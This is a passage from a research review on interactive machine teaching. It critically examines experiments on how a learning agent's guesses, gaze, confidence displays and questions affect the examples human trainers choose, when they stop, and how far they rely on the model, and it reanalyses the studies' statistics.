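| Biased towards the nearest bin | no significant change reported | more outer-ring examples | better |
| No shape feature | more accurate for the outer ring | more examples, and more of them from the outer ring | worse |

None of the three types of learner produced both more accurate estimates by trainers and better learning. Seeing the open-minded learner's guesses made trainers more confident that it had learned the rules, which made their estimates more accurate, but it learned no better than before.

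With the biased learner, trainers used the guesses to choose more useful examples, but their final estimates did not become significantly more accurate. They may still have understood the learner better near the beginning, when the wrong guesses would have been most useful, but they gave their ratings only at the end. A rating partway through could have shown whether trainers recognised the bias before they changed their examples.

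Trainers' impressions only partly matched the results. Whichever type of learner they taught, they found it much easier to tell what it didn't know when they saw its guesses. They did not find it significantly easier to choose informative examples or to know when to stop, even though those teaching the biased learner did choose better examples when they saw its guesses.

The evidence for the change in performance is weaker than its p-value (below 0.0001) suggests. The 87 people did two rounds each, which gives at most 174 final scores, but the test has 1,925 residual degrees of freedom, roughly the number of independent observations it assumes. It probably treated the learner's score after every example as independent, although successive scores of the same learner are closely related.

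### Did the learner's confidence add anything?

Another group taught the biased learner while it made its guesses at a fixed speed, so they could see which bin it expected but not how confident it was. Compared with people who saw the variable speed, they gave a similar number of examples and chose a similar share from the outer ring, and their learners performed about equally well. None of these differences was significant.

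The comparison could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The degrees of freedom in the paper's tests suggest that about 28 people saw the variable speed and 21 the fixed one. With groups of this size, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations, which is large for a study of teaching, but would usually miss a difference half that size.

Speed may have helped trainers judge the learner. Those who saw the fixed speed tended to overestimate how well the learner knew the outer-ring rule, perhaps because they assumed it was always confident. But they also found it easier to know when to stop (p = 0.006) and were happier to teach the learner again (p = 0.02). Huang and colleagues suggest that a constant speed was simpler to interpret, but these trainers may also have found it easier to decide when to stop because they overestimated what the learner knew.

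Everyone in this comparison saw the learner's guess, so its speed may have added little useful information. When a learner moves towards the wrong bin, the trainer knows which kind of object to demonstrate next, whatever the speed. Confidence should matter more when the guess is correct, because it could help the trainer tell whether the learner knew the answer or was lucky.

### When the learner cannot represent the rule

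Huang and colleagues write that trainers kept demonstrating outer-ring objects to the learner without a shape feature "until they finally realize it is impossible". The trainers became less willing to teach that learner again (p = 0.001). The paper does not explain why the learner performed worse, but one likely reason is that the extra examples led it towards another wrong rule.

Suppose a learner without a shape feature considers only two rules, "nearest bin" and "same colour", and uses whichever one it believes for every object. It starts with equal belief in both. Two inner-ring demonstrations fit "nearest bin" but not "same colour", so its belief in "nearest bin" rises to 0.997. It then assigns a probability of 0.90 to the correct bin for inner-ring objects.

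The trainer then sees the learner guess wrongly on the outer ring and demonstrates eight objects there. By coincidence, five of them fit "same colour", one fits "nearest bin" and two fit neither. The learner is now 99.7% sure that the rule is colour. The extra teaching has undone what it had learned about the inner ring, where the probability it gives to the correct bin has fallen to about 0.05.

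This learner would also look confident, because it would indicate the bin of the same colour at about 90% of its top speed, the fastest it can move in this example. A trainer could discover the problem from its wrong guesses, but its speed would be misleading.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) explains why ordinary measures of uncertainty miss this kind of failure. A robot that updates its belief in the usual way estimates which of its rules is correct, but not whether any of them is. The paper therefore has the robot also estimate how well its rules explain the person's behaviour, by treating β, which expresses how closely the person follows a rule, as unknown instead of fixed. If β is close to zero for every rule, the person's choices look random under all of them, which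 suggests that the robot's rules leave something out.

In the colour example, the ten demonstrations are about 90 times as likely if the trainer chose bins at random as if the trainer followed the colour rule. A learner that compared the two would detect that something was wrong, even though it strongly favoured colour over distance. But the method can fail when a wrong rule fits reasonably well, because the robot may wrongly attribute the remaining errors to the trainer's carelessness. Bobu and colleagues expect this to happen more often when the robot has more rules to choose from, and it would then take many more examples to expose the problem.

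A robot that has the relevant feature can ask for help more precisely. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), 12 people showed a robot arm how to carry a mug while keeping it away from a laptop and from people, among other goals. The initial demonstrations had taught the robot one of these goals poorly. People gave new demonstrations in three conditions, in balanced order: with no guidance, after watching the robot perform the task, or after it had named the feature it was unsure about.

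The robot's performance improved only when it named the feature, rising by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. It fell by 0.018 without guidance and by 0.016 after people had watched the robot. These changes are small, and part of the difference may come from the learning program, which gave extra weight to the named feature when it processed the new demonstrations. The researchers had also arranged for the robot to always name the right feature. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a follow-up, found that naming the feature also helped when people only had to choose between two movements.

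A learner with no concept of shape cannot name shape as the missing feature. It could at most report that its rules do not explain the demonstrations, and the trainer would have to work out why. Its wrong guesses might then be useful evidence, since they would occur mainly on outer-ring objects. Huang and colleagues consider it a benefit that trainers recognised the learner's limits, even with worse performance. That seems reasonable if the trainer can then add a feature or decide not to use the learner, but the experiment gave trainers neither option.

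### A robot that looks at the bin it expects

Huang and colleagues repeated the task with a PR2, a wheeled robot with two arms and a movable head. They used only the biased learner, because the guesses had improved its performance online. The 17 participants were students aged 18 to 26. Each held up an object, watched where the robot looked and put the object in the correct bin. As in the online study, they taught first without the robot's gaze and then with it. They knew the robot had lost its memory between rounds, but nobody told them what its gaze meant.

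Nine people realised that the robot's gaze had to do with its belief about the sorting rule. The other eight thought it was looking at where the object had come from or acknowledging the demonstration. When the robot turned towards the bin in front of it, the movement looked like a nod.

The nine participants who understood the gaze chose more outer-ring objects when they could see it (p < 0.02), and their robots learned better (p = 0.01). Their estimates became more accurate only for the inner ring, where the robot's bias towards the nearest bin already gave the right answer. None of these improvements was significant among the eight who misunderstood the gaze. Huang and colleagues do not report a direct test of the difference between the two groups. With so few people, an improvement can be significant in one group and not in the other even if the true effects are similar.

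The people who misunderstood the gaze still said it was easier to tell what the robot knew (p = 0.049) and when to stop (p = 0.036). Both results only just pass the usual threshold, and the questionnaire had seven questions, so one of them could easily be due to chance.

Almost nobody noticed that the robot moved its head at different speeds, so the robot study provides very little evidence about whether a display of confidence would help people who noticed it. In the online study, the learner's movement across the screen was easier to see, but it also gave no significant benefit.

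### Could practice explain the improvement?

In both studies, everyone taught first without the guesses. The paper's reason for this order is that people who saw the guesses first could work out how the robot learns and use that knowledge in the round without them. Huang's thesis, *Optimizing for Robot Transparency* (2019), similarly explains that without guesses, people have to plan their examples in advance, and knowing the robot's limitations would affect that plan.

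The fixed order prevents this problem, but people may teach better the second time simply because they have had practice. Huang and colleagues tried to reduce this risk with the practice task and the quiz. They also argue that the first round gave people no information about what the robot had learned. But that round did give them experience of choosing objects, and someone who had mostly used the inner ring might try the outer ring next time for variety.

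The results for the other types of learner do not rule out practice as the explanation. The open-minded learner may not have improved because it was already easy to teach, and the learner without a shape feature could not have mastered the task however well people taught. The biased learner may therefore have been the only one with much to gain from practice. The eight people who misunderstood the robot's gaze had the same practice as the other nine but did not improve significantly. This is some evidence against the practice explanation, but eight people are too few to settle the matter.

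A group that taught twice without guesses would show how much people improve through practice. Researchers could also assign people at random to teach with or without guesses. *Demonstration Based Explainable AI for Learning from Demonstration Methods* (Gu, Croft and Kulić, 2024) used separate groups to test a different kind of display. Its 26 participants taught a simulated robot to reach goals on a grid, giving five demonstrations at a time. After each set, one group watched five sample runs of what the robot had learned, with successes and failures in proportion to its actual record.

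Everyone who saw the sample runs taught the robot to reach a goal from every starting square. In the other group, six people used all ten sets of demonstrations, and four of them still fell short. At the end, people who had seen the sample runs were also better at predicting which goal the robot would reach. They were right in 4.8 of 5 cases on average, compared with 3.9 for the others, although a data error had removed six people from this comparison. They did not feel that they understood the robot significantly better, which is the reverse of what happened with the people who misread the PR2's gaze.

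These results make it more plausible that trainers teach better when they can see what a learner has learned, because the groups taught the same task and practice cannot explain the difference between them. But the results do not confirm that a single guess during a demonstration is enough. Gu and colleagues interrupted the lesson to show whole runs from different starting points, including places the trainer might not have thought to check. A guess shows only what the learner expects for the object the trainer has already chosen.

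### Would explaining the gaze help?

Huang and colleagues report in their introduction that the effects of gaze were stronger when participants "know explicitly about the feedback they should expect". But the researchers did not explain the gaze to anyone. They grouped participants by who had worked out its meaning on their own, and they suggest in their discussion that future work could try explaining it.

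People who worked out what the gaze meant may have taught better for other reasons, such as paying closer attention or knowing more about how robots learn. Huang and colleagues partly accounted for such differences by comparing each person with their own first round. But this comparison cannot show who would have improved most in a second round without gaze.

Better teaching may have helped people understand the gaze, as well as resulting from that understanding. Someone who mostly demonstrates inner-ring objects sees the robot look at the correct bin each time, which is easy to mistake for acknowledgement. Someone who tries several outer-ring objects sees it look at the wrong bin, and later at the right one as it learns, so they have much better evidence that the gaze shows the robot's guess.

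To test whether an explanation helps, researchers would have to assign it at random and compare everyone in the two groups, including people who misunderstood the explanation or worked out what the gaze meant without it. Comparing only those who understood would bring back the same problem.

Such a study would need many more people. Among the nine who understood the gaze, the average improvement in the robot's performance was about one standard deviation of the individual changes. Suppose this is the true benefit of understanding, and that an explanation raises the share who understand from 53%, as in the robot study, to 90%. The groups would then differ by an average of 0.37 standard deviations, and researchers would need about 115 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The benefit could be smaller, since explaining the virtual dog's speed did not measurably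 improve learning.

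## Can a display of uncertainty make training worse?

In Huang and colleagues' online study, the display lowered final performance only for a learner that could not represent the sorting rule. Li, Whiteson and colleagues (2015), in *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward*, report a similar result for an agent that could learn its task, the computer game Tetris. Trainers who saw a graph of the agent's uncertainty gave almost five times as much feedback as those who did not, but their agents finished with a lower average score. The difference in scores could easily be due to chance, so the study does not show that the graph did harm. However, the extra feedback brought no measurable benefit, possibly because of how the agent calculated its uncertainty.

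### What the agent counted as uncertainty

In Tetris, pieces made of four blocks fall one at a time onto a stack. Each filled row disappears, and the game ends when the stack grows past the top of the board. The agent placed each piece where it predicted it would get the best feedback. The Tetris program in Knox and colleagues' experiments used the same method, called TAMER.

The trainer presses one key for +1 and another for −1, and can press several times for emphasis. If the agent predicted +0.2 for a placement and the trainer gives −1, the agent lowers its prediction for that placement and for similar ones. It does not add up future rewards, because TAMER assumes that the trainer has already considered a move's long-term consequences. In this version, the agent learns nothing from silence, so a trainer with no opinion about a placement can safely do nothing, whereas a random key press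 would change the prediction arbitrarily.

The agent calculated its uncertainty separately from these predictions. It described each board with 46 numbers, such as the height of each column and the number of holes, and measured how far the present board was from the three most similar boards on which it had received feedback. With *d*₁ as the distance to the nearest of these, its uncertainty was

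*U* = 0.55*d*₁ + 0.30*d*₂ + 0.15*d*₃

If the distances are 2, 4 and 6, *U* is 1.1 + 1.2 + 0.9 = 3.2. When the trainer gives feedback on the present board, that board becomes the nearest one, at a distance of zero. The three distances are then 0, 2 and 4, and *U* falls to 0 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. Whether the feedback was right makes no difference:

| Trainer's response | Uncertainty afterwards | Agent's prediction for the placement |
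|---|---|---|
| No key press | 3.2 | unchanged |
| Correct feedback | 1.2 | more accurate |
| Wrong feedback | 1.2 | less accurate |

This measures data coverage, or how much feedback the agent has received on similar boards, but not what it has learned from that feedback. The Tetris agent would count a board as familiar even if the feedback on it was contradictory. With the virtual dog, by contrast, if a trainer rewards a step and later punishes the same step in the same place, the two signals cancel out and the dog's action entropy returns to where it started. Action entropy can also mislead, since a trainer who is consistently wrong can make the dog certain of the wrong task.

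The coverage measure also does not account for which placement the trainer judged. After one punishment for dropping a piece on the left, the agent treats the whole board as familiar, even if it has learned little about dropping the piece anywhere else. Li and colleagues chose a simple measure because they expected it to attract as much feedback as possible, and did not try to find the best one.

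### How the graphs changed the training

Li and colleagues recruited 70 people online and assigned them at random to three groups. They excluded 19 who never started or who accidentally trained several agents, leaving 51. One group saw only the game. Another also saw a bar for each piece, showing the agent's uncertainty on an axis marked "high" and "low". The third saw a bar for each game, showing how many lines the agent had cleared. The instructions explained the graphs, and people could train their agent as often as they liked for seven days.

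The researchers then tested each agent for 20 games without its trainer. In the table, training time, pieces and key presses are multiples of the average for the group with no graph.

| | No graph | Uncertainty graph | Performance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 16 | 19 | 16 |
| Training time | 1 | 2.3 (p = 0.05) | 3.2 (p < 0.02) |
| Pieces placed during training | 1 | 3.7 (p = 0.076) | 6.7 (p < 0.01) |
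| Key presses | 1 | 4.9 (p = 0.016) | 2.7 (p = 0.034) |
| Key presses per piece, calculated from the rows above | 1 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Final score (lines cleared per game) | 926.5 | 645.1 (p = 0.24) | 1241.8 (p = 0.27) |

The multiples come from *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework* (Li, Hung and colleagues, 2013), an earlier report of the same experiment that gives the increases as percentages. The later article uses phrases such as "2.2 times more", which could mean either 2.2 or 3.2 times as much.

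Both graphs kept people training for longer. Those who saw the uncertainty graph pressed keys more often per piece than the group with no graph, while those who saw the performance graph pressed them less than half as often. The performance-graph group may have been content to let a good agent play. A good agent also survives longer, so its trainer sees more pieces in each game.

### Did the uncertainty graph harm learning?

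Li and colleagues' own test does not support their claim that the uncertainty graph "led to worse agent performance". They had predicted that the graph would improve scores, but the p-value they report, 0.24, is from a one-tailed test for a decrease in scores. A one-tailed test of their prediction would give p = 0.76, and a two-tailed test would give about 0.48. The printed *t* values can't be used to check these figures because they are the thresholds for significance, not the results of the tests.

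The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval for the effect of the uncertainty graph from about 1,080 fewer lines per game to about 520 more, so the graph could have ruined the training or improved it by half. Scores varied widely between agents, with a standard deviation of about 1,160 lines. The researchers would have needed roughly 270 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of the size they observed. The advantage of the performance graph is just as uncertain.

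They also point out that the agents in the uncertainty group did worse than the others throughout training. But they tested the same agents after every 200 pieces, and when someone stopped training, they carried that agent's final score forward. A few poor agents could therefore lower the group's whole curve, so the consistent gap adds little evidence beyond the comparison of final scores.

### Were trainers trying to bring the bar down?

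Li and colleagues suspected that some trainers had pressed keys just to reduce the agent's uncertainty. To look for signs of this, they used principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of features that vary most. The first combination mainly reflected stack height and the number of holes, and accounted for 45% of the variation. The second reflected whether the stack was higher in the middle or at the sides, and accounted for 9%.

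For the first 300 pieces, all three groups gave feedback on similar boards. After that, trainers with the uncertainty graph gave feedback on a wider range of stack shapes, including many with a hump in the middle. Within this group, those who kept to a narrower range had better agents.

This pattern is consistent with trainers being distracted, but poor training could also have caused it, because a badly trained agent builds more misshapen stacks for its trainer to respond to. The comparison was also visual, with no statistical test, and a group that gives more feedback will tend to cover more of the plot even if its members choose boards in the same way. A wide range is not necessarily bad, either. The graph was meant to draw feedback to unfamiliar boards, and an agent whose trainer responds only to tidy boards gets no guidance on how to recover from a messy one.

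Li and colleagues then simulated a distracted trainer. In the recorded sessions of the group with no graph, they added a random +1 or −1, with probability ε, to each placement that had received no feedback. They trained a new agent on each altered session and repeated this ten times per trainer for several values of ε. As ε rose, the agents' uncertainty and scores both tended to fall. At ε = 0.25, both were close to the averages of the real uncertainty group.

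With ε = 0.25, the simulation reproduced the agents' uncertainty over the first 400 pieces but overestimated it later. With ε = 0.5, it fitted the later period better, but its final score was much too low. Li and colleagues suggest that trainers became more distracted once their agents had stopped improving, when random feedback could do less damage.

The simulation confirms that careless feedback can lower the uncertainty bar while making the agent worse. It is weaker evidence that the real trainers were careless. The researchers chose ε to best match a score difference that may be due to chance. They also treated every silence as a neutral opinion, although some trainers may have looked away or been satisfied. They did not check whether the extra key presses were wrong. One way to check would be to have a strong Tetris program rate the same placements and count how often each group's feedback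 disagreed with it.

Li and colleagues had predicted that empathetic people would train better agents if they saw the uncertainty graph, but among trainers who saw it, higher empathy on a questionnaire was correlated with lower agent scores (*r* = −0.73, p = 0.004). Perhaps empathetic trainers felt they had to respond to an agent that looked unsure. However, they did not give significantly more feedback than others who saw the graph, the correlation appears to be based on 13 people, and it was one of 24 that the researchers tested.

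Li and colleagues sum up their interpretation with a maxim from research on organisations, "you get what you measure", meaning that people work on the measure they are shown and neglect other goals. The amounts of feedback fit this interpretation well, and the scores would too if the differences were real. But any moving graph might make training more interesting, and no group was shown an irrelevant graph to test this.

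### A certainty score that helped people decide when to stop

People seem to have made better use of a certainty score in Weitekamp, Harpstead and Koedinger (2024), *AI2T*. AI2T is a program that learns to solve arithmetic problems step by step so that it can later check pupils' work in tutoring software. The teacher demonstrates a few solutions, then the program proposes steps and the teacher marks them right or wrong. The program shows a score next to each proposed step, from −100% (certainly wrong) to 100% (certainly right).

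The score comes from a learning method called STAND, which keeps many possible rules at once and checks how far they agree. For example, suppose the program has seen that 7 + 7 requires carrying a 1 and 2 + 2 does not. Three rules fit both examples: carry if the sum is at least 10, if the top digit is at least 5, or if the bottom digit is at least 5. For 6 + 3, only the second rule is met. If the score for carrying were simply the share of rules met minus the share not met, it would be 1/3 − 2/3 = −33%. STAND's real calculation is more elaborate, but it also gives a low score when plausible rules disagree.

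If the teacher marks carrying as wrong here, the program discards the rule about the top digit. If the teacher mistakenly marks it as right, the program discards the other two rules, including the correct one, and becomes certain of a false rule. So a wrong answer can raise this score too, but unlike the Tetris measure, this score depends on what the answers imply.

Weitekamp and colleagues tested the score in simulations with an ideal teacher. They calculated how often a change in the score for an unseen step went in the right direction, up for correct steps and down for incorrect ones. STAND did considerably better than two common methods, random forests and XGBoost, which were right only about half the time. On multi-column addition problems, however, STAND's changes went the wrong way more often than not for the first 60 training problems. Steps with a score of exactly 100% were correct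 99.8% of the time in addition and 100% of the time in fractions. For steps with a score of 90% or more, the figures were 93% and 96%.

A teacher who relies on these scores can still miss a problem, because the scores cover only the steps that the program proposes. If the program overlooks a valid step, the teacher won't see a low score for it.

Twenty people then taught AI2T in two studies. In the first, the scores appeared only in a diagram of possible solutions, and none of the ten participants mentioned them. In the second, the scores also appeared in the window where people marked the steps. Five of the ten noticed them, and four took them into account when deciding whether to stop. One of the four said, "I definitely would have stopped teaching it earlier" without the low scores.

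Three of the four who used the scores trained a program that was perfect on 100 new problems in both addition and fractions, compared with two of the other six. A difference this large would often arise by chance (p = 0.52 by Fisher's exact test). The four taught only slightly more fraction problems than the others, an average of 15.8 compared with 15. People who noticed the scores may simply have been more careful. Weitekamp and colleagues acknowledge that a randomised experiment would give stronger evidence.

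The participants' agent also had a mechanism for learning the order of steps, which the simulated agents in the test of score changes lacked. Participants taught it only 9 to 14 addition problems, so it is unclear whether changes in the score were reliable that early in training.

### Colours that show annotators where to look

Kassem Sbeyti, Holstein and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study, *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention*, in which 120 people corrected boxes that a computer vision model had drawn around cars, pedestrians and other objects in street scenes. For a randomly assigned half of them, the border of each box ranged from blue to red according to how unsure the model was of its position. The instructions explained the colours and told people to check every box but pay particular attention to the red ones.

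The researchers measured accuracy by dividing the area that a box shares with the correct box by the total area the two cover. A box 100 pixels wide that is 5 pixels too far to one side scores 95/105, or about 90%. The model's boxes averaged 86.9%. People without the colours raised this by about 1.4 points, to 88.28%, and people with them raised it by about 2.1 points, to 88.98% (p = 0.03 for the difference between the groups, two-tailed). People with the colours also took 7.2% less time per image, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.086, two-tailed).

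The colours changed which boxes people edited. Without them, people were less likely to edit a box the more uncertain the model was about it, but with the colours they were more likely to. Li and colleagues had hoped to redirect people's effort in this way in Tetris.

Several differences may explain why it worked better here. The model did not learn during the session, so people could not treat its uncertainty as a score to bring down. Their bonus depended on how accurate their boxes were. They could also see the correct edge of most objects if they looked closely, whereas a Tetris trainer may not know whether a placement was good.

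The colours also made people less likely to edit blue boxes. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues warn that this would do harm if the model's uncertainty estimates were wrong, which is more likely early in training. Before the experiment, they adjusted these estimates to match the model's real errors, so they did not test misleading colours. They also did not retrain the model on the corrected boxes to see whether it improved.

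### When people see the model's answer as well

A display that includes the model's answer can cause anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. This matters most in active learning, where the trainer labels the examples that the model has selected as hardest. If the trainer just repeats the model's guess, the model becomes more confident without learning anything.

Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, tested this by having 36 people teach a model to predict whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year. The model always selected the person for whom its prediction was least certain. One group of 12 saw only that person's details, another also saw the model's prediction, and a third saw the prediction with a bar chart of the reasons for it. Each participant labelled 20 people for a model early in its training and 20 for one near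 the end.

| Early model | No prediction | Prediction | Prediction and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels that agreed with the model | 55.0% | 58.3% | 62.9% |
| Labels that were correct | 66.7% | 62.1% | 63.3% |
| Improvement in the model's accuracy (percentage points) | 13.7 | 11.7 | 11.8 |

The model's improvement did not differ significantly between the groups. However, compared with seeing the prediction alone, also seeing the reasons helped people who had done well in a practice round label more accurately, but made the others less accurate (p = 0.03 for the interaction). Those who had done less well in practice also agreed with the model more often when it was wrong.

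Seeing the reasons did help people judge the model's overall progress, which matters for deciding when to stop. They trusted the early model less and the late model more. The prediction alone did not have this effect. The same chart could therefore help a trainer with this judgement and still mislead them about a particular example. These findings are tentative because each group had only 12 people. The charts also did not include a confidence figure.

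Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, found that showing people an AI's confidence did not prevent anchoring, even though the display warned them when the AI was unsure. Participants checked the accuracy of sentences written by one AI model, with different kinds of help from another. The main analysis covered 280 sentences for which the assisting AI's confidence was 62% or lower, which the display labelled "low". The assisting AI was right on about 60% of these, so its confidence was fairly accurate.

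Even so, when the assistant was wrong, people who saw its verdict and confidence made significantly more mistakes than people without help (p = 0.042). The increase was not significant for people who saw only the verdict. Jain and colleagues do not report a direct test between these two conditions, so adding the confidence figure may not have increased mistakes, but it did not protect people from the wrong verdicts.

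Raters did better when they saw only the assistant's search results and selected quotations. Their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the assistant had judged correctly, and did not fall on the others (61.5% without help and 64.0% with it). In a later round, when the raters had more practice, this help no longer made a significant difference, and the full display of reasoning, verdict and confidence lowered their accuracy.

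Other recent experiments suggest that people often fail to notice when they are relying on a model too much, though none of these experiments showed participants a confidence figure. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 annotators shifted their labels towards a language model's suggestions and felt more confident, but worked no faster. In *The Explanation Makes Sense* (2026), Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues had 124 people judge the political leaning of news articles before and after seeing a model's label and explanation. Participants' confidence rose whether or not the model's label matched the publisher's usual leaning, and the odds of changing their answer were about three times as high with a detailed explanation as with a brief one.

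The effort needed to correct an answer also matters. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. When people had to supply the right figure after rejecting a wrong one, they accepted more wrong figures. Requiring trainers to enter a correction each time they disagree could therefore make anchoring worse.

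### Which properties of a display have researchers tested?

These studies suggest that the effect of a display depends on much more than whether it shows uncertainty. Few of the relevant properties have had a direct test:

| Property | Why it may matter | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Whether it shows uncertainty or performance | Trainers may work on whichever figure they see | Li and colleagues randomised this. Both graphs increased feedback, but the effects on learning are unclear |
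| Whether wrong feedback improves the figure | Trainers could lower the agent's uncertainty without teaching it anything useful | Simulation only |
| Whether the figure matches the agent's real errors | Trainers may neglect mistakes that the agent makes with confidence | Weitekamp and colleagues tested this in simulation. None of the studies compared accurate and misleading figures with people |
| Whether it points to particular items | Trainers can direct their effort to where it is needed | Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues found more accurate corrections with coloured boxes than without |
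| Whether it reveals the agent's answer | Trainers may copy the answer | Ghai and colleagues and Jain and colleagues randomised this and found harm for some people or items |
| Whether trainers notice it | An overlooked score cannot help | More people noticed AI2T's scores after a redesign, but its two versions also differed in other ways |

The Tetris graph and AI2T's scores differ in most of these respects, so comparing the two studies cannot show which property caused the different results. The people also had different tasks. AI2T's teachers knew the correct answer to every step and aimed for a perfect program, while the Tetris trainers had no fixed standard to reach and could stop whenever they liked.

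## Should trainers be told the agent's doubts, its conclusions or how it learns?

An agent can tell its trainer what it is unsure about, show what it has learned, or point out that the trainer is wrong about what it knows. Designers can also train people to teach that kind of learner, without regard to the agent's current state. In the experiments so far, trainers improved most clearly when a message gave them a specific idea of what to do next. They often taught better without feeling that they understood the agent more.

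### Questions that show what the robot has learned

Many robots learn a person's preferences by showing two ways of doing a task and asking which is better. They usually choose the question whose answer should be most informative. But people also draw conclusions about the robot from its questions, as Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021) point out in *Here's What I've Learned*. In their main example, a robot putting away dishes has learned where to stack them but not how high above the table to carry them.

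| Aim of the question | The two options | What a person is likely to conclude | What the answer tells the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| To inform the robot | Carry the dishes low and stack them, or carry them high and leave them elsewhere | The robot is unsure about both height and stacking | Which height the person prefers |
| To inform the person | Start low and end high, or start high and end low, stacking the dishes both times | The robot is unsure only about height | Nothing, because the average height is the same |
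| To do both | Stay low throughout, or start high and come down, stacking the dishes both times | The robot is unsure only about height | Which height the person prefers |

To find questions that do both, the robot picks the question *Q* with the highest value of

*I*(θ; *q* | *Q*) + λ × *P*(*z* | recent questions)

*I* is how much the robot expects to learn about the person's preferences θ from the answer *q*. *z* is the robot's present knowledge, given as the average and variation of each feature (such as carrying height) in the behaviour it would now produce. *P* is the probability that someone who has seen the last few questions would assign to *z*, and λ sets the weight on being understood.

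To estimate *P*, the robot assumes that people expect its questions to resemble the behaviour it has learned. The likelihood of a question is proportional to exp(−*d*²), where *d* is the distance between *z* and the averages and standard deviations of the features across its two options. Suppose features run from 0 to 1, and the robot has learned to stack dishes with an error of 0 and no variation, and to carry them at an average height of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.3. If both options stack the dishes perfectly and their heights are 0.2 and 0.8, their averages and standard deviations equal *z*, so *d* is 0.

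If the high option instead has a stacking error of 1, the average and standard deviation of the stacking error are both 0.5. Then *d*² = 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and a robot with this knowledge is only exp(−0.5) = 0.61 times as likely to ask the question. It is only 0.22 times as likely to ask three such questions in a row, so they fit better with a robot that doesn't know how to stack dishes.

In simulations, robots that used the combined rule learned as quickly as robots that asked purely informative questions. Simulated people learned no more about what the robot knew from the purely informative questions than from random ones. But the simulated people interpreted questions exactly as the robot assumed, which favours the method. An online survey gives some evidence that real people make similar inferences. Fifty people saw questions the robot had chosen to be revealing, and on average they correctly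 identified which of three preferences it was sure about.

Habibian and colleagues then had ten people teach a real robot arm using both types of question. The arm's learned behaviour matched their preferences about equally well with either type, but people found the combined questions easier to answer and more revealing. In a follow-up, ten other people taught the arm which cup to pick up, which shelf to put it on and how far back to place it. The researchers secretly prevented the robot from learning which cup. After twelve combined questions, people recognised that it had learned the shelf and the distance but not the cup. After twelve purely informative questions, their average ratings of what it had learned were near the middle of the scale for all three.

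In another task, the same people could stop teaching as soon as they thought the robot was ready to stack dishes on its own. It was usually ready after two to four questions. People stopped after about six combined questions, but answered all twelve when the questions were purely informative. Combined questions therefore saved them about six answers, though they still answered more than necessary.

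This method spares people from having to decode a separate signal. Chao and colleagues found with the robot Simon that people can easily mistake a gesture meant as a request for something else. But, like naming a doubtful feature, the method can reveal only doubts that the robot can represent. The robot in the follow-up could represent differences between cups, so it could keep asking about them.

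The people in these studies also did not choose what to teach; they only answered the robot's questions. The results therefore show that revealing questions can help people judge what a robot knows and when to stop, but not whether they would help people choose better examples.

### Showing trainers what the robot can do

People may have stopped earlier simply because they liked the behaviour they saw, without thinking about the robot's confidence. Towards the end of a session with combined questions, both options looked much like what the robot had learned.

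In *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration*, Sena and Howard (2019) tested a more direct way of showing trainers what a robot can do. Thirty people guided a robot arm through a small maze to teach it to reach the goal from anywhere in a starting zone. In one condition, after each demonstration, participants saw a map of the paths the robot would take from 140 starting points, with successful paths in green and failed ones in red.

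Sena and Howard measured teaching efficiency by dividing the share of starting points from which the robot succeeded by the number of demonstrations. If the robot succeeds from 90% of starting points after nine demonstrations, the efficiency is 10%. The median rose from 7.6% without the map to 13.4% with it (p = 0.006). They call this an improvement of about 180%, but the median rose by 76%, to about 1.8 times its value without the map. Rules about where to start the next demonstration raised efficiency only to 14%, which was not a significant further gain. Each person taught in all three conditions, and the paper does not mention varying the order of the conditions, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

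A map is harder to draw for a complicated task, so in a second experiment the robot performed the task instead. Thirty-six plant nursery workers, in four groups of nine, taught a robot arm to remove any of 100 plants from a tray. Each worker had three sessions of up to 15 minutes.

| What the robot performed during teaching | Average efficiency | Redundant demonstrations | Plants not covered by the teaching |
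|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.8% | 54 | 18% |
| The plant the teacher had just demonstrated | 13.9% | 51 | 23% |
| Plants the teacher chose to test | 15.3% | 39 | 18% |
| Five fixed plants, in the corners and the centre | 23.5% | 6 | 31% |

The last column is calculated from the paper's total counts, assuming that they cover all 27 sessions in each group. People who saw the five test plants gave far fewer redundant demonstrations and had the highest efficiency, but they left the most plants uncovered. Each performance took about 25 seconds, so the five took more than two minutes after every demonstration. These teachers may have run out of time or stopped too soon. A display can therefore make each demonstration more useful even if the robot learns less overall.

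Teachers who chose their own tests were not much more efficient than those who saw nothing during teaching. Sena and Howard conclude that novices don't know how to test whether a robot can apply what it has learned to new cases. Repeating the last demonstration did help teachers avoid demonstrating the wrong plant. Nobody in that group made this mistake, while each of the other groups made it three or four times.

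In the mug-carrying study by Merker and colleagues, people's new demonstrations helped the robot after it had named the feature it was unsure about, but not after they had watched it perform the task. This may be because the robot identifies its doubts by looking for features that vary a lot across the demonstrations. If someone always holds the mug upright but carries it past the laptop at distances from 5 to 50 cm, they may not mind how close it gets, or they may have been concentrating on the mug. The robot can't tell which, so it says it is unsure about the distance and asks for demonstrations that take it into account. Someone who watches the robot pass the laptop once sees only one distance, so they can't tell that the robot is unsure about it.

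### An agent that corrects its trainer

An agent can also try to work out what its trainer believes about it and speak up when that belief seems wrong. Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026) built such an agent in *What Do You Think I Think?* It imitates what psychologists call second-order theory of mind, which is reasoning about what one person thinks another believes.

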